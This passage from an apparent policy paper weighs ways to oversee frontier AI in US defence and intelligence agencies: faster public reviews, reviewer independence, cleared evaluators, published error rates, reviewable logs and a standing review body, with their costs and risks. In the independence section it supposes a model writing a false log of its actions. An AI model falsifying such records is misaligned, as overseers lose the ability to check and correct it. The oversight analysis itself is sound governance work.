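A public summary of a model's faults needs to come out quickly. The British report on 2024 appeared in December 2025, so readers could wait almost two years to learn about an error from January 2024. A summary published that late would be useful as history and as evidence of whether an agency generally tests its models, but it would not help readers decide whether to trust the current model.

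The nuclear board's weekly reports come out much faster. An AI reviewer could write a short unclassified report at the end of each test, giving the error rates and leaving the examples in a secret annex. Officials would then check two pages for secrets instead of redacting a hundred.

#### Independence

The Agent X case shows that legal independence is not enough if reviewers accept the agency's account of what happened. A complete log of an AI model's actions would let reviewers check an agency's claims directly, which they could not do with an unrecorded conversation between an officer and a journalist. But if the agency kept no log, or the model wrote a false one, reviewers would have less evidence than they did in the Agent X case, where they could at least interview the officer.

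Independence also requires protection from dismissal. The president appoints the nuclear board's members, so dismissals could leave it without a quorum, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The chief justice chooses the surveillance court's judges from federal judges, who have lifetime appointments, so a president could not remove them in the same way.

### Proposals for AI, and what they would cost

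#### Cleared independent evaluators

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, outlines a scheme in which developers would need authorisation to sell AI to the federal government. Outside assessors would periodically audit the developers' security. The scheme is meant to prevent the theft and misuse of models, but the government could also use it to have cleared evaluators measure the models' errors on classified networks.

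The expense would be small. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each, including offices and equipment, would cost $4 million a year, while the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements were worth up to $200 million each. A test might add two weeks to a deployment, unless it ran alongside the security checks. Leaks are a more serious risk. Thousands of analysts already use the models, so ten more people with clearances would be a small addition, but evaluators who moved between agencies would see more than most analysts do.

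Opponents can say that the Pentagon already tests each new model and that a second test would slow deployment for little benefit. That objection would be much stronger if the Pentagon published its results, because without them nobody outside can tell how much a second test would add. Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge that strict rules could discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme.

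#### Published aggregate statistics

Faiza Patel suggests that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI, and these could include error rates. ODNI already publishes an annual count of surveillance targets and searches. Compiling similar figures for AI would take little extra work if agencies were already auditing their models, and it would not delay deployment. The risk of a leak would be low if agencies reported only broad categories.

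The surveillance figures show that accurate numbers can easily mislead. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' information rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in a year. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that they had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023. A headline could accurately report either the rise or the fall, but neither comparison shows how many searches agents had made with the FBI's filter.

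Opponents can also point to a possible side effect of the same programme's search rules. The FBI reports high compliance (98.9%, according to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers*, 2026), but the privacy board's staff worried that the rules had also made agents reluctant to run proper searches. Analysts might likewise avoid a useful model after reading that it makes mistakes in 1% of its summaries, even if tired people make them more often. Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing the error rate for comparable human work alongside the model's.

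#### Logs that reviewers can open

Senator Gillibrand's June 2026 bill would require logs for the Pentagon's riskiest uses of AI. A wider rule could make agencies keep every prompt and answer and let cleared reviewers read them without asking the office that used the model. The wider rule would have prevented the problem with the FBI's filter, where nobody could reconstruct what users had done.

Saving the logs would cost little and should barely slow the system. If ten thousand analysts made five requests a day and each exchange took up 100 kilobytes, a working year's logs would fill a little over a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Reviewers would also need a copy of each retired model to repeat a suspicious task, so contracts would have to let the government keep one.

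One archive would show everything an agency's analysts had asked, so a spy who copied it would learn what the agency knew and what it was trying to find out. Long storage also harms privacy. Under section 702, agencies must eventually delete data that nobody has reviewed, but logs could preserve copies of messages after the originals were gone. At the FBI, an automatic marking tool may already have led the bureau to keep some data too long.

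These are good reasons to keep each programme's logs separate, limit who can open them and delete most of them after perhaps two years. The case for keeping no logs is weaker, because the agency already holds the far larger archive of intelligence that the model reads.

#### A standing technical review body

Ashley Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI. Mitch and colleagues describe a new institute in the Commerce Department with power to inspect developers and suspend their operations. Neither proposal is quite a British-style commissioner for classified AI, but a single body could combine Deeks's focus on secret uses with the technical inspectors and legal powers that Mitch and colleagues describe.

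A body that reviewed the use of frontier AI by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would cost about $40 million a year, at a cautious guess. Leveson's office has a budget of £15.31 million for 2025–26, the American nuclear board costs roughly twice as much, and AI specialists are expensive. The sum is tiny compared with a defence budget of about a trillion dollars. Recruiting enough people who understand frontier models and can get a clearance would be harder than funding the body.

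Opponents argue that such bodies duplicate work and continue after they are needed. In 2017 the nuclear safety board's chairman proposed abolishing it because he thought the Energy Department could oversee its own safety. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to cost industry more than the other options they compare. Staff at a central body would also see secrets from many agencies, so one disloyal employee could do more harm there than in most offices.

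How much delay the body would cause depends largely on whether it could stop a deployment. The surveillance court approved the counter-narcotics programme 48 days after refusing it, and that interval alone would exceed the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. A body that could only make recommendations would cause less delay, but the Los Alamos case shows how long a serious problem can remain after an agency accepts a recommendation. Congress could let the body stop deployments only for uses where an error might kill someone or could not be undone, such as choosing targets. Agencies could then install a new model for routine summaries while reviewers were still checking it.
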